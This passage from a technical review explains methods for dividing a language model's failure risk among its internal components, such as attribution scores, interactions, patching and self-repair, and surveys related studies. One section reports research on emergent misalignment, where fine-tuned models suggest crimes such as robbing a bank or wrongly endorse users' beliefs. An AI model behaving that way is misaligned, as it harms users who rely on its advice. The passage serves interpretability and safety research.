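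They also point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their scores, which are neither complete nor linear. Adding 5 to every score changes the sum but not the ranking or the method's calculations. This is correct, but it shows only that the theorem doesn't prove the scores fail. The learned scores might still predict the effect of a small change poorly, since the training never tests for that.

The argument from direct optimisation is stronger, and Arora and colleagues have evidence for it. Their method's official score was 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, while the runner-up scored 1.95. Their lead was smaller on a measure that rewards finding a very small set of sufficient components, and integrated gradients did slightly better on that measure for some types of component.

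The two methods are also closely related. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to a version of integrated gradients that gives the middle of the path the most weight, minus the average over components. The scores can depart from this and respond to how components work together only after further training.

The scores from this approach can't be shares of a 1.6% failure rate, or of any other total, because training by simple gradient descent keeps their sum at zero. A developer who wants to know which components to switch off should optimise for that directly and accept that the scores won't be shares. Someone who needs shares for a budget or a report should choose a complete method and not use its scores to predict interventions.

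### Reporting interactions separately

A developer can also avoid forcing a joint effect into individual shares by listing it as a separate item. Let v(∅) be the risk with both components at their baselines, v(1) and v(2) the risk with only one of them on, and v(1,2) the risk with both on. The interaction is

I = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

The baseline risk, the effect of each component alone and the interaction add up to the full risk, with no need for a rule about how to divide the joint part. For the four original cases, where the baseline risk is zero, the rounded results are:

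| Risk | First alone | Second alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Saturation | 0.632 | 0.950 | −0.601 | 0.982 |
| Hard threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With two components, a removal effect is the component's effect alone plus the whole interaction, and a Shapley value is the effect alone plus half the interaction. The sign of the interaction helps a developer plan a repair. If it is positive, removing either component also removes the joint effect, so the developer can choose the one that contributes less to the model's harmless work. If it is negative, the components overlap, and the developer may have to remove both.

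In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to connections inside language models. They sort groups of connections into AND gates (a later component needs all its inputs), OR gates (any one input is enough) and ADDER gates (the inputs add up). Corrupting one connection at a time in a normal run reveals AND and ADDER gates but misses OR gates, because another input is still enough. Restoring one connection at a time in a corrupted run reveals OR and ADDER gates but misses AND gates, because a single restored input has no effect.

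Gradient estimates miss the same kinds of connections, and more of them. A search that removes connections one after another can find part of an OR gate, since the last remaining input becomes essential once the others are gone. According to Chen and colleagues, a gradient at the normal state finds none of it. They therefore run both a corrupting search and a restoring search. Connections that only the corrupting search finds belong to AND gates, those that only the restoring search finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need comparable cut-offs, because a stricter cut-off in one makes some additive connections look like parts of AND or OR gates. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, and AND gates often joined routes for different functions that were all necessary.

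With more than two components, the interaction between two of them can depend on the state of the others. If R = g₁g₂g₃, the interaction between the first two components is 0 when the third is off and 1 when it is on. A full account would list the interaction for every group of two or more components, which for 32 heads means more than four billion interactions. The Shapley value compresses this list by dividing each interaction equally among the components in its group.

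Stopping at pairs is more practical. Measuring all 496 pairs of 32 heads takes 529 runs per prompt, including the baseline and each head alone. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it takes about 525,000. Estimating interactions with second derivatives takes less compute, but saturation makes these estimates inaccurate, as it does with first derivatives. In the saturation case, the second derivative at the actual state is −0.055, eleven times smaller than the interaction of −0.601. A developer will therefore usually measure interactions only within a small group of suspected components. Choosing that group by first-order scores alone can miss components that back each other up, because they can all score close to zero.

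## Checking scores against interventions and correcting them

Activation patching checks a component's score directly by rerunning the network with the component set to its baseline and measuring the removal effect.

A first-order score is a poor estimate if it differs greatly from the effect of removing the component. Path-integrated scores and Shapley values needn't match removal effects, so the fair test is to set all the components to their baselines at once and compare the change in risk with the sum of the scores.

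Patching is also imperfect, because the replacement can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, and other components can compensate for the change.

### Activations that no prompt would produce

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching one neuron at a time will eventually create unnatural activations. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the second neuron's value from the second prompt into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. The argument works for almost any shape, but not for a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, because any combination of natural values stays inside the box.

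In tests, three common intervention methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that ordinary prompts never use. For example, switching off a head might lower the harm score through such a pathway, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the head normally causes harm.

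*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a partial safeguard. It measures how far each patched activation lies from the normal range and flags a patch as suspect if the activation is far from that range and the patch has a large effect. Important components also have large effects, so a flag is only a reason to repeat the test with other replacements.

### Components that compensate

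In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two ways to measure an attention layer's importance in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the answer token. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output and recompute the rest. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most of their 1,209 factual prompts. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later ones.

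Two changes in later layers explained the gap. Another attention layer contributed more, and feed-forward blocks that normally push down the leading answer pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour for single heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

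They attribute perhaps 30% of this compensation to the final normalisation, which involves no backup component. Suppose a head contributes 0.3 to the correct token's score of 15. Removing the head lowers the score to 14.7. If the removal also makes the residual stream 2% smaller, normalisation scales up what remains by about 2%, which brings the score back to 14.99, so the head appears to have almost no effect.

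Compensation occurs in experiments that delete components. According to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), it also occurs when heads stay active but lose accuracy because their weights are stored in 4 bits.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation is already present before anyone removes a component. They studied neurons that help four chat models judge whether a statement is true. They paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer, then gradually moved the neuron's activation from its normal value (a dose of +1) to its value on the paired statement (−1). As the neuron's signal weakened, later components that opposed it did so less, roughly linearly. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably in this way or in the opposite direction. The paper uses the term "counterweights" for those that oppose the signal.

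The dose scale also helps compare baselines. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the neutral midpoint is 2.5. An average activation of 2 gives a dose of −0.33, slightly towards "false". Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.67, well beyond the false statement's dose of −1. Zeroing therefore pushes the model towards "false" rather than simply removing the neuron's influence.

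Layers also oppose each other in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction.

A gradient can account for later components that offset a component's effect, because it follows every path from that component to the output, including the paths through the offsetting components. If these respond in proportion to the change in the component, they reduce the first-order score and the removal effect equally. Gradients can't account for a backup that does nothing until another component is removed.

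In a well-known example, three heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, copy the name "Mary" to the output when the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

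Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the network is intact, because both can have the same activation, a gradient of zero and no removal effect. Their method therefore measures each candidate's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. In the earlier example with risk 0.08(g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂), removing the second component has no effect while the first is on and an effect of 0.08 once the first is off, an increase due entirely to their interaction.

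The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers first removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was detecting backups for the original three heads. Replacing the exact measurements with gradient estimates in both states worked almost as well. Once someone has identified the main components, a developer can therefore search for their backups with little compute by switching those components off and running the backward pass again.

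Whether compensation is a flaw in the test depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to switch off a head should use the removal effect, which includes compensation. But if the question is which components produced last month's failures, a removal effect of zero doesn't prove that a head played no part. McGrath and colleagues also point out that responsibility could lie with the layer that acted or with the parts that would have replaced it, and that an experiment alone can't settle which.

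### When direct contributions and patching disagree

The Euler shares of a tail mean used each component's direct contribution to the final score. Nadaf's results suggest that these contributions can poorly predict what patching would find. The experiments used two reward models, which score answers during the training of other models and so resemble a judge that scores harm. The reward, like the gap between two token scores, is the sum of direct contributions from the attention and feed-forward blocks once the final normalisation is fixed.

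Nadaf ranked the 64 blocks of each model by direct contribution and by patching effect. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. For one pair of answers in the first model, the last feed-forward block had the largest direct contribution, 5.60 reward units, but almost no patching effect. The first feed-forward block had the largest patching effect, 30.31, and an unremarkable direct contribution.

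The early block's result makes sense because every later layer depends on that block's output. Nadaf explains the late block's result by redundancy, but only the final normalisation comes after the last block, so no later block could have replaced it. The last block may instead contribute similar amounts to the better and the worse answer, so that swapping its activations would change little. The exact correlations also mean little because the experiment used only three pairs of answers per model. Even so, direct contributions can divide up a recorded score, but they don't predict what would happen if a developer removed a block.

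### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang try to predict removal effects more accurately by keeping the second-order term that first-order scores drop from the Taylor expansion. With the gradient g and the second derivatives H as before, and d for the difference a − a₀,

removal effect ≈ g·d − ½ d·Hd.

The first term is the first-order score, and the second corrects for how the gradient changes along the way. For a head whose activation has 128 entries, H has 16,384 entries, but the calculation never needs to write them out:

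1. Run a backward pass to get g, and keep a record of the calculation so that it can be differentiated again.
2. Multiply g by d, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number, treating d as a constant. The result is the vector Hd, called a Hessian-vector product.
4. Multiply Hd by d, halve the result and subtract it from the first-order score.

In the earlier example with (a + b)² failures, where a is 3 and b is 1, the gradient is 8, so the first-order scores are 24 and 8. The second derivative is 2, so the corrections are ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 and ½ × 2 × 1² = 1. Subtracting them gives 15 and 7, which equal the removal effects exactly because the function has no terms above second order.

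Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the first-order score to get a reliability score. A value far below 1 suggests the first-order score is accurate, and a value near 1 means its error may be as large as the score itself. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, flagging components with values above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose first-order scores were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

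One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by activation patching but 27th by first-order score, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The method flagged the head because its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to twelfth.

A single correction isn't enough when the curve bends sharply. In the saturated attention example, the true change in the attention weight is 0.4997 and the first-order estimate is 0.0027. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.013, because the slope and curvature are both tiny at the starting point. Zhang and Wang also divide the move into several equal steps and recalculate both terms at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate is 0.476.

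Tests on several models compared the method's scores with results from activation patching. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John in the name task, and factual statements in the facts task.

| Model and task | First-order score | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
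|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

In Pythia-410M, correcting with a single step more than doubled the error. Patching changed the activations so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly approximated the curvature along the rest of the path, and the correction overshot. A developer who uses the correction should therefore check that adding steps doesn't change the result much.

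The Gemma result is harder to explain. Using five steps reduced the error only from 43% to 41%, although in Zhang and Wang's theory the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, which would be 25-fold here. Applying integrated gradients to each head separately also left an error of about 41%, although this method should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either the output changes too abruptly for so few steps to capture, or something other than curvature causes most of the remaining error.

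The correction may not save any compute, because each head needs its own Hessian-vector product, which takes more compute than the single forward pass patching needs to measure the head's effect exactly. Zhang and Wang compare their method mainly with integrated gradients, which they estimate would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for the larger models, but patching is the more obvious comparison. The reliability score saves compute only by limiting the multi-step correction to flagged components, since computing the score already requires the Hessian-vector product. The work is probably more valuable for explaining where the errors come from than for avoiding experiments.

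The correction applies only to components changed one at a time. In the (a + b)² example, the corrected scores add up to 22 instead of 16. The missing −6 comes from the interaction between the heads, which depends on the mixed second derivative in a and b. Zhang and Wang leave such terms out, so even a perfectly corrected score measures the effect of removing a component, not its share of the total.

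### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use activation patching to correct the estimates. They noticed that on a single prompt, the first-order scores of many components are off in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of components exactly, finds the median error in the sample and adds it to the estimates it hasn't checked. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

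For example, if the errors in a sample of five are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.124. Adding the median improves most of the other estimates, while adding the mean would make most of them worse. In the experiments, the median worked better than the mean in all nine settings.

In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer and used the results to shift the scores of the rest. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same computing time only on measuring the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to include neurons with small estimates as well as large ones, because calculating the shift from the largest estimates alone increased the error in eight of nine settings. Since every unmeasured neuron gets the same shift, the method improves the sizes of their scores but not their order.

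For an aggregate risk, a head's average effect over many prompts matters more than its effect on a single prompt. The error in a head's first-order score tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging the scores doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on one set of prompts and used them to correct the averages on another. On factual completions, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

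On the name task, however, the same correction increased the error for one model by 52%. The method had measured each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate was large, and the errors there were probably not typical. Where the correction helped, it took between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as learning the errors had used. A developer with only Angell and colleagues' 313 requests would do better to use that compute to patch the most important heads directly.

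### Testing groups of components

One-at-a-time tests can't show whether a ranking identifies a group that produces a behaviour together. *MIB* (2025), short for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests this by keeping a ranking's top components as they are and replacing all the others with their activations on a contrasting prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

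faithfulness = (gap with the top components − gap with none) / (gap in the full model − gap with none),

where the gap is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with no components kept and 3 with the top 5% kept, the faithfulness of that 5% is 0.75. If the top components include only those that favour the right answer, the gap might be 6, and the faithfulness 1.5.

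The benchmark repeats this for groups of different sizes, plots faithfulness against size, and takes two measures from the curve. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards finding components that strengthen the behaviour. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises both too little of the behaviour and too much. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends the second measure for explaining everything a model does to produce a behaviour, including an undesirable one. The second measure suits failure risk better, because a group of heads that fails three times as often as the full model doesn't explain the model's failure rate.

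The Matryoshka method of Arora and colleagues, which trains its scores on groups of random size, suits this kind of test. For a group size k, it sets how strongly a component i with score sᵢ keeps its normal activity to

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and c is a constant chosen so that the values of α add up to k. A component with α = 1 behaves normally, and one with α = 0 takes its activation from the contrasting prompt.

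With three components that score 2, 0 and −2, a group size (k) of 1 gives α values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A group size of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with k, so the groups are nested, and any component in the top ten is also in the top twenty. The method is named after Russian dolls, which nest in the same way. Many components change at once during training, so a backup component can receive a high score when the main component is partly switched off.

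The method had the highest benchmark score, 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the curve, and a ranking that reproduced the model exactly at every group size would score 1, so 5.6 means that the selected groups exaggerated the preference for the right answer several times over. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the area depends mostly on large groups and that even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Their alternative measure counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small groups. The method's lead was smaller on that measure. Together, the results are good evidence that the method finds components that can drive a behaviour, but the score of 5.6 does not measure how accurately the method accounts for the original model.

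When Arora and colleagues scored a chat model's weights, they found that a small fraction of them can strongly influence how the model behaves.

### Checks to report

Anyone who publishes component scores for a failure risk should report a few checks with them. The easiest is the sum check, for scores meant to be complete. The report should give the risk in the actual state and at the baseline, the sum of the scores, and any gap between that sum and the difference in risk, with the gap's standard error.

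Testing individual scores requires interventions on prompts that weren't used for scoring. A developer could score the heads on half of the requests, remove some heads on the other half, and compare the measured effects with the predicted ones. For first-order scores, the two should match. For path-integrated scores and Shapley values, the comparison shows how much they differ from the removal effects. The removed heads should include a random sample of low-scoring ones, because testing only high-scoring heads can't reveal important heads that the scores missed. The developer should also report whether the model still answers harmless requests well, because removing heads can also lower the failure rate by making the model write nonsense.

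These tests can require many samples. If a model fails on 1.6% of its answers and a head accounts for 0.5 percentage points, about 5,000 answers with the head on and 5,000 with it off are enough to make the effect twice its standard error. For a head that accounts for 0.05 points, it takes about 500,000 of each. In a model with a thousand heads, most will have effects too small to confirm this way, so the developer may have to test them in groups or use a continuous harm score.

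The best way to find interactions between components is to remove the highest-scoring ones together and compare the effect with the sum of their separate removal effects. A joint effect much larger than the sum suggests that the components can substitute for one another, and a much smaller one suggests that they depend on one another. If the joint effect is small even though the scores are high, components outside the group may be compensating, and the developer should recalculate all the scores with the group switched off.

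Finally, the scores should be stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined which connections an integrated-gradients method selects in a Llama chat model. Changing both the baseline and the way of combining scores across prompts reduced the overlap between selections to 0.086, on a scale from 0 (no shared connections) to 1 (identical selections). At that level, two selections of 100 connections each would share about 16.

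The choice of prompts also affects the scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different sets of connections, and recommends analysing each template separately. For harmful requests, the developer should therefore repeat the scoring on resampled requests, on reworded ones and with at least two baselines, then report the range of each component's share. If a head's share is positive with one baseline and negative with another, the developer should publish both numbers rather than their average.

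## What has been found for harmful and mistaken outputs

No published study seems to have divided a language model's failure rate among its components. Researchers have instead used scores to pick out components that might be responsible, then changed those components to see whether the bad behaviour changed too. The scores usually measure a proxy for the failure, such as the probability of one word, and the proxy can change very differently from the failure rate.

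### Latents behind misaligned answers

A model trained to give bad advice on one subject can start giving malicious answers on others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the model before and after such training, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen on 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token, and had a language model grade the answers. The latent that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, which they named "toxic persona", ranked only tenth by increase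 in activation.

This method needs a copy of the model from before the bad training, and a rise in activation doesn't show that a latent causes anything. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore ranked latents by their attribution for the contrast between failing and acceptable completions, with average activations as the baseline. They used 35 pairs of completions from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

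For each model, the researchers steered with the 100 highest-scoring latents out of about two million. They weakened each latent in the misaligned model to see whether its answers improved, and strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether its answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the new answers. Compared with the 100 latents that had the largest activation differences, more of these latents changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

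The same latent ranked first for both models and had the strongest effect of all those tested. Strengthening it raised misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The latent is most active on heated political argument, and a model steered with it writes aggressively.

The experiments are good evidence that attribution ranks candidates better than activation differences do. They don't show how many of the misaligned answers this latent caused, because steering can raise an activation far above its usual level. Suppose the latent's activation is normally 1 and its effect is proportional to its activation. Steering that adds 10 could then increase misaligned answers by 53% even if the normal activation accounted for only about 5%.

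The pairs also come only from prompts that produced both kinds of answer. A prompt that fails every time has no acceptable answer to compare, and one that fails once in 100,000 tries will rarely provide a failing answer, so neither is likely to affect the scores. The proxy is the log-probability of whole completions, which is closer to the failure than the log-probability of a single word would be. Still, 35 bad completions can't cover many of the ways a model can misbehave.

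*SteerCheck* (2026) explains why showing that random directions have less effect, a common defence of steering results, is weak evidence. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction. It is therefore almost at right angles to whatever drives the behaviour, and many loosely related directions would have more effect. Latents with large activation differences are a harder comparison because they also have some connection to the bad behaviour.

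### Neurons that affect more than one risk

Training a model to resist one risk can increase another. *One Risk Down, Another Up* made 166 comparisons on 32 models with defences against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks. In 77% of the comparisons, a risk that the defence didn't target changed significantly, and most of these changes were increases.

To look for a cause, the researchers scored the feed-forward neurons of three small models. They used the probability of the word "Sure" as a proxy for complying with misuse, and the probability of "Yes" as a proxy for agreeing with a privacy violation.

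The researchers used integrated gradients, raising one neuron at a time from zero to its actual activation while the other neurons kept theirs. Each score therefore estimates the effect of removing that neuron, not its share of a total. For each risk, they averaged each neuron's scores over 200 prompts and ranked the neurons by the absolute value of that average.

They then intervened on larger and larger groups of top-ranked neurons until adding more hardly changed the word's probability. This selected between 0.3% and 2.2% of the neurons for each risk. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, the method selected 656 for a bias risk and 787 for a privacy risk. The two groups shared 132 neurons, whereas random groups of the same sizes would share about four. Some of the overlap may come from neurons that make any agreeable answer more likely, since "Yes" and "Sure" are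 both agreeable openings.

When their activations rose, 58 of the 132 shared neurons moved both risks in the same direction, 52 lowered one risk and raised the other, and 22 had unclear effects.

Returning these 52 neurons to their activations in the original model partly reversed a side effect of the bias defence. The defence had raised the probability of "Yes" on the privacy prompts from 14% to 55%, and restoring the neurons lowered it to 43%, reversing about 30% of the rise. Restoring random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. In the five cases where a defence had increased another risk, restoring the neurons with opposite effects reversed between 21% and 95% of the increase in the proxy.

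In Gemma-2-2B, the probability of "Yes", the proxy for risk, rose almost tenfold, from 4% to 38%, while the privacy risk score, which measures how far the model's judgements depart from people's, rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. Dividing the rise in the proxy among the model's components would therefore reveal little about how much the risk rose.

The researchers tested the measured risks in a final experiment. They repeated the defence training but kept the weights of the neurons with opposite effects fixed. This removed between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase in risk in the five cases. A figure above 100% means that the risk ended below its original level. The result is for the whole group of neurons, so it doesn't show how much any one neuron contributed.

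When a neuron affects more than one kind of failure, separate risk budgets can each add up exactly and still fail to show the trade-off. Suppose a neuron adds 0.3 percentage points to a model's misuse rate and subtracts 0.2 points from its rate of privacy failures. A team responsible only for misuse would want to turn the neuron down, and a team responsible only for privacy would want to leave it alone.

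A developer can make the trade-off explicit by weighting each risk. If a misuse failure counts twice as much as a privacy failure, the neuron's share of the combined risk is 2 × 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.4. This weighted sum works for path-integrated scores and Shapley values because both are linear. It doesn't work for the tail mean of the combined harm, because the worst cases for the combination may not be the worst cases for either risk. The weighted sum also requires signed scores, so a ranking by absolute size isn't enough.

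### Mistakes with a known right answer

When researchers know the correct answer, they can use a more natural proxy for failure, the classifier's loss on the correct label. This loss is smooth and rises as the mistake gets worse, and researchers can compute its gradient without a judge.

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used this gradient to find the filters behind the mistakes of ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each misclassified image, they took the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to every weight and averaged it over each filter. The resulting scores measure sensitivity without a baseline activation, and they don't show whether increasing a weight would raise or lower the loss.

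Early filters have large gradients on almost every image, so Levin and colleagues subtracted each filter's validation-set average from its gradient size and divided by its standard deviation. Suppose one filter averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a misclassified image where their values are 5.5 and 0.4, they score 0.5 and 3, so the second filter ranks higher. This method is sensible for finding what is unusual about one mistake, but it could be seriously misleading for aggregate risk, because a filter that contributed heavily to every mistake would look ordinary.

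Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. But switching off filters rarely corrected the mistake. The best result came from switching off about 30, which corrected 12% of the misclassified images.

Adjusting the filters worked better than removing them. Levin and colleagues took one training step on a single misclassified image and changed only the 150 highest-scoring filters, about 0.6% of the total. This corrected the image as often as updating the whole network did. The result partly follows from the method, since a training step reduces the loss most through the weights with the largest gradients.

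The step's effect on other images is more informative. For each image, the researchers found the ten misclassified images in a separate test set with the most similar filter scores. These were often misclassified in the same way, such as beagles classified as basset hounds. The step on the original image corrected more of these ten when it changed the high-scoring filters than when it changed random ones. The scores therefore group mistakes that a developer can repair together, though they don't measure how many mistakes each filter causes.

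A language model's mistake can span many tokens, so there may be no single label to compare. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and used the gap between its score and that of a better token. Four language models proposed the position, and people checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. Replacing the wrong token with the better one had to correct the rest of the answer. The gap also had to exceed 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the better one.

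Most failures didn't meet these conditions, and the researchers obtained usable pairs for about 196 of 926. The share was 17% on GAIA2 (long tasks with tools), 20% on EvalPlus (coding), 21% on IFEval (instruction following) and 41% on MATH (mathematics).

They divided each gap among the input tokens with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind RelP, which in effect uses a baseline of zero. They also traced the scores through the residual stream at each layer and position, but not through individual heads or neurons. They then inspected the results by hand. On three of the tests, they could find a plausible cause for most of the usable failures from the input tokens' scores alone. In one case, the small model Qwen3-0.6B used a comma despite being instructed not to. According to the scores, the word "commas" in the prompt hadn't counted against the mistake, though it did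 in a larger version of the model.

Tracing through the layers still left many failures in mathematics unexplained. For example, one model had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" with the next digit and chose 0 instead of 1. Knowing which input tokens it relied on doesn't explain how it got the calculation wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors need neuron-level analysis.

"Explained" here means that people saw a convincing pattern, which is a fairly loose standard. An intervention provides stronger evidence, since hiding about two of the highest-scoring input tokens, on average, was enough to stop the model from producing the wrong token. But requiring one identifiable wrong token excludes errors that build up gradually, so the success rate on the usable fifth of cases probably doesn't apply to the rest.

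Tan and colleagues also found that the scores became more negative in larger models that corrected the mistakes. This is partly because the scores roughly add up to the gap, which becomes negative once a model prefers the right token. The more interesting result is that the instruction's tokens, which hadn't counted against the mistakes in the smallest model, clearly did in the larger ones.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise mistakes from the overall pattern of attribution. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate each block's output, and mapped how the transcoders' latents influenced one another and the output at each reasoning step. They then trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from properties of the map, such as its density and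 the number of active latents.

AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a random wrong step a higher score than a random correct one, so guessing would get 0.5. The classifier's AUROC was 0.92 on artificial arithmetic problems and 0.70 on school word problems. When trained on the arithmetic and tested on the word problems, it reached only 0.57, so the signs of a mistake differed between the tasks.

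In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) but multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The map included a very active latent associated with multiplication, and setting it to zero made the model add first and reach the right answer. The attribution explains the model's chosen output, while only the separate classifier judges whether that output is a mistake. The repair is a good demonstration, but one example can't show how many arithmetic errors the latent causes.

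### Components that predict a failure

Another approach starts with labelled failures and looks for components whose activity predicts them, without using gradients. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that a small set of neurons predicts when a language model will hallucinate (make up a plausible but false answer), and that the same neurons predict this across subjects.

Two later studies support only part of this. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that could use only a small share of the neurons. Using nine of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia questions. But when they repeated the selection on resampled data, the overlap between the chosen sets averaged only 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7 with a neuron that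 the classifier had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier can pick either, so its choice doesn't show which one matters to the model.

Switching off the nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers didn't produce the same drop, and Cavus and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the nine neurons have a causal effect. But if these neurons mainly caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the researchers selected neurons that predicted correct answers as well as those that predicted false ones.

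There is less support for the claim that the neurons work across subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on six subjects, including law, finance and code, in five models. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject used for training and 0.56 on the others. A developer who defined the risk as false answers in general would therefore probably need to select neurons separately for each subject.

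Even excellent prediction may not lead to a repair. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, and it missed 79 of the 144 dangerous ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations told dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98, so the activations contained information that was missing from the model's answers.

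The researchers found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder latents associated with dangerous cases. They set the 20 most strongly associated latents to their average levels in the cases the model had caught, but this corrected none of the 79 misses. The latents were a poor match for the failure because they distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones rather than missed dangers from detected ones. The autoencoder may also have been at fault, since it was trained on only about 63,000 token activations and was far from sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 latents active at once.

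A direction based on the failure did better. Basu and colleagues subtracted the average activations in missed cases from those in detected cases, then added a large multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answered. This corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 detections into misses.

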